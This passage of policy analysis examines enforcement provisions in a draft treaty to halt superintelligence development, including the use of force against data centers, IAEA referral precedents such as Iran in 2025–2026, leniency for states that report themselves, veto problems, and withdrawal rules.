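Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the treaty depends on deterring every government, including those that expect to benefit from building it. They prefer to state the possibility of force explicitly, which most treaties do not, because a clear threat deters better and the text can then limit how states use force. They also say that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

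MIRI worries that if governments doubted they could stop a rogue project, they might abandon the treaty and join the race.

The legal basis is doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, and a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General took that view in 2004. But the panel said that a state facing a more distant threat should go to the Security Council. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Council unanimously condemned the strike.

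Supporters can reply that a state could not safely wait until a superintelligence was about to attack. This argument is serious for a project close to superintelligence but weak for a run just above the ceiling, since dozens of existing models have used more compute than that. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can tell in advance which run will be dangerous. If so, a state that bombs a data center can't show that the strike was necessary.

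Another reply is that state parties would have consented to Protective Actions by joining. Members of the African Union similarly consent in its founding treaty to intervention by the Union to stop genocide and other grave crimes. But that intervention requires a decision by the assembly of members, whereas the MIRI draft lets one state decide. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties, and states outside the agreement would not have consented to Protective Actions.

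Force could also start a war, especially if the suspect has nuclear weapons. Under the MIRI draft, the parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but a government whose data center has been bombed may not agree that the attack was measured. Scher and colleagues argue that data centers can probably be shut down without much collateral damage, and that gathering chips in declared facilities makes them easier to disable. Gathering the chips helps if a state openly breaks the treaty, but not if it hides a cluster outside the declared facilities.

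Sabotage is less likely to start a war. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear program but didn't end it.

Finally, a government might use a suspected data center as a pretext for attacking a rival. The public statement and the ban on taking territory would make such an attack harder to justify. The council's review offers less protection because it comes after the strike and requires consensus, which would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring a panel of technical experts to examine the evidence before any use of force. It could also reserve force for runs comparable to the largest current ones, around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and rely on sanctions and seizure below that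 level.

### What happened after nuclear referrals

The IAEA's board has referred several countries to the Security Council for violating their nuclear safeguards duties. The three most contested cases had very different results.

| Country | Referral | First Council sanctions over the nuclear program | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 and February 2003 | October 2006 | Six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 |
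| Iran | February 2006 | December 2006 | A deal in 2015 that later collapsed; second referral in September 2026 |
| Syria | June 2011 | None | Wider access for inspectors after the government fell in December 2024 |

After the first referral of North Korea, the Council only called on the country to reconsider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program. The agreement broke down in 2002, and North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Council imposed sanctions only after the first nuclear test, more than thirteen years after the first referral. It tightened them many times, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

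The Council responded faster to Iran, in a little over ten months, but Iran still expanded from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 by 2013. It accepted limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, so the pressure helped produce a deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and the UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

The IAEA's board referred Syria to the Security Council almost four years after Israel bombed the reactor at al-Kibar. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

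Even Iran's ten months would be far too slow for a compute treaty, because 37 H100s could finish a prohibited run in that time. The Council can move faster when its permanent members agree. In September 2013, it ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons about five weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. Still, referral is more useful against a government that keeps a hidden program going for years than for stopping a particular run.

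### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

Iran told the IAEA on June 12, 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Nobody has inspected the plant since, and the agency doesn't know its exact location, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law passed in late June 2025, citing the agency's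 failure to condemn the attacks.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the strikes, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times, but it can't verify this. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were hit again.

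On September 9, 2026, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China would probably block any action.

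Little had changed by late November. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and it proposed "incremental steps" toward renewed inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors had recently visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

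The dates support part of each account. The noncompliance finding came before the strikes, so the strikes cannot have caused it. But the inspectors lost track of the stockpile only after the strikes, when Iran kept them out.

A strike on a data center could also make its chips hard to account for. If the building had held 10,000 H100s, investigators might not know how many were still inside when it was hit. If 1,000 had been moved out beforehand, they could finish a prohibited run in 12 days. The treaty should therefore require the state that carried out the strike to help inspectors recover serial numbers from the wreckage.

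### Making honest reports worthwhile

A government that discovers a violation on its own territory has a reason to report it only if reporting costs less than silence:

penalty after reporting + benefit given up < chance of exposure × penalty after exposure

Leniency for states that report themselves works best alongside good detection. Suppose a state that stays silent about a prohibited project has a 30 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would bring a penalty of 100 units. The expected penalty for silence is then 30. If the state would face the full 100 for reporting itself, it will stay silent. If it would face only 20, it will report, unless it would also lose more than 10 by ending the project. But if the chance of exposure is only 10 percent, the expected penalty for silence falls to 10, and a penalty of 20 for reporting is too high.

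The IAEA's board has been lenient with states that disclosed their own undeclared nuclear work. After Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons program, the board found it in noncompliance but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium and, much earlier, separated some plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of noncompliance. Critics saw favoritism toward an American ally. To avoid similar complaints, a compute treaty should set the terms of leniency in advance.

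Competition law offers a stronger incentive to confess. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution. After the Justice Department made this protection more certain in 1993, applications for it rose from about one a year to more than one a month. This works because each member fears that another will confess first. A government running a secret data center alone has less to fear, but its chip smugglers, cloud providers and construction firms could race each other to report it. Protecting the first of them to report might expose more sites than leniency for governments would.

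A state that reports its own prohibited training run should receive less leniency the further the run has progressed. Otherwise it could finish training, report itself and keep a copy of the model. A state that reports during construction could face only extra monitoring, while one that reports a completed run should also surrender the hardware.

Under the MIRI draft, only state parties may keep large collections of AI chips, provided they accept supervision. MIRI also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters and helping poorer states pay for monitoring. These benefits could discourage honesty if a state could lose its chips for reporting a single violation. Access should depend on whether a state cooperates after a violation, since a state with a clean record may simply not be looking for violations.

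The threat of force may be the greatest deterrent to reporting. A state's own report of a prohibited run is credible evidence of a violation, which is what another state needs to justify a Protective Action. Force should no longer be necessary if the reporting state has halted the run, but the draft has no provision to that effect. One could be added that bars parties from using force against a state that reports promptly, halts the run and admits inspectors within a day. This protection would end if the run resumed.

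### Suspects with a veto

Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto those measures against itself. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the matter went to the UN General Assembly, where 141 states voted to demand a withdrawal and five voted against. Russia ignored the demand. A similar vote over a hidden data center could embarrass a government and help other states coordinate their own sanctions, but it couldn't force the government to shut the data center down.

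The MIRI draft has the same weakness in its executive council, where the United States and China can veto inspections of their own territory. Penalties also require consensus, so if American officials found a hidden cluster in China, China could block both a finding that it had broken the treaty and any order to accept more monitoring or surrender hardware.

Protective Actions, however, don't need the council's approval. The United States could claim a right to sabotage a Chinese data center even though it could not get the council to order one extra inspector into China. The draft makes the mildest responses the hardest to use against the United States and China, the two states that matter most.

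The treaty could instead list mild responses that begin automatically once a panel of technical experts confirms a violation. The suspected state would have to admit more inspectors, and both sides would stop shipping chips to it. If it refused, the other power could withhold an equal amount of its own computing capacity from inspection until the dispute ended. General international law already allows countermeasures of this kind, which are reversible and don't involve force. The other power should not respond by exceeding the training ceiling too, because that would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

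### Non-parties and withdrawing states

Besides the chip embargo on states outside the treaty, MIRI proposes banning imports of their AI services, so that their companies can't profit from undercutting supervised companies. Only the UN Security Council could bind a state outside the treaty, and a party that used force against that state would have to justify doing so under the UN Charter alone.

A state that wants to leave the treaty is more worrying, since it may already have thousands of chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained and that it would be out of the treaty the next day.

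Article XV of the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice before a state withdraws. During that time, the departing state must send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal rules that they found in other treaties. The departing state would have to give up some of its most valuable technology in return for little more than a lower risk of sabotage or attack.

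The article also sets no deadline for switching off the chips. A state with 1,000 H100s that expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice could complete about 31 prohibited runs in 12 months. The treaty should require a departing state to switch off its covered clusters as soon as it gives notice. Other states should treat a refusal as a violation, because the treaty still binds the departing state during the notice period.

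Scher and colleagues also suggest ways to prepare for a withdrawal before any state gives notice. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or require chips to get regular approval from several states to keep working. They could also put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Hackers might steal the codes for the switches, and a government might use the switches in an unrelated dispute. Regular approvals seem safer than switches, because a chip that wrongly loses its approval can be turned back on.
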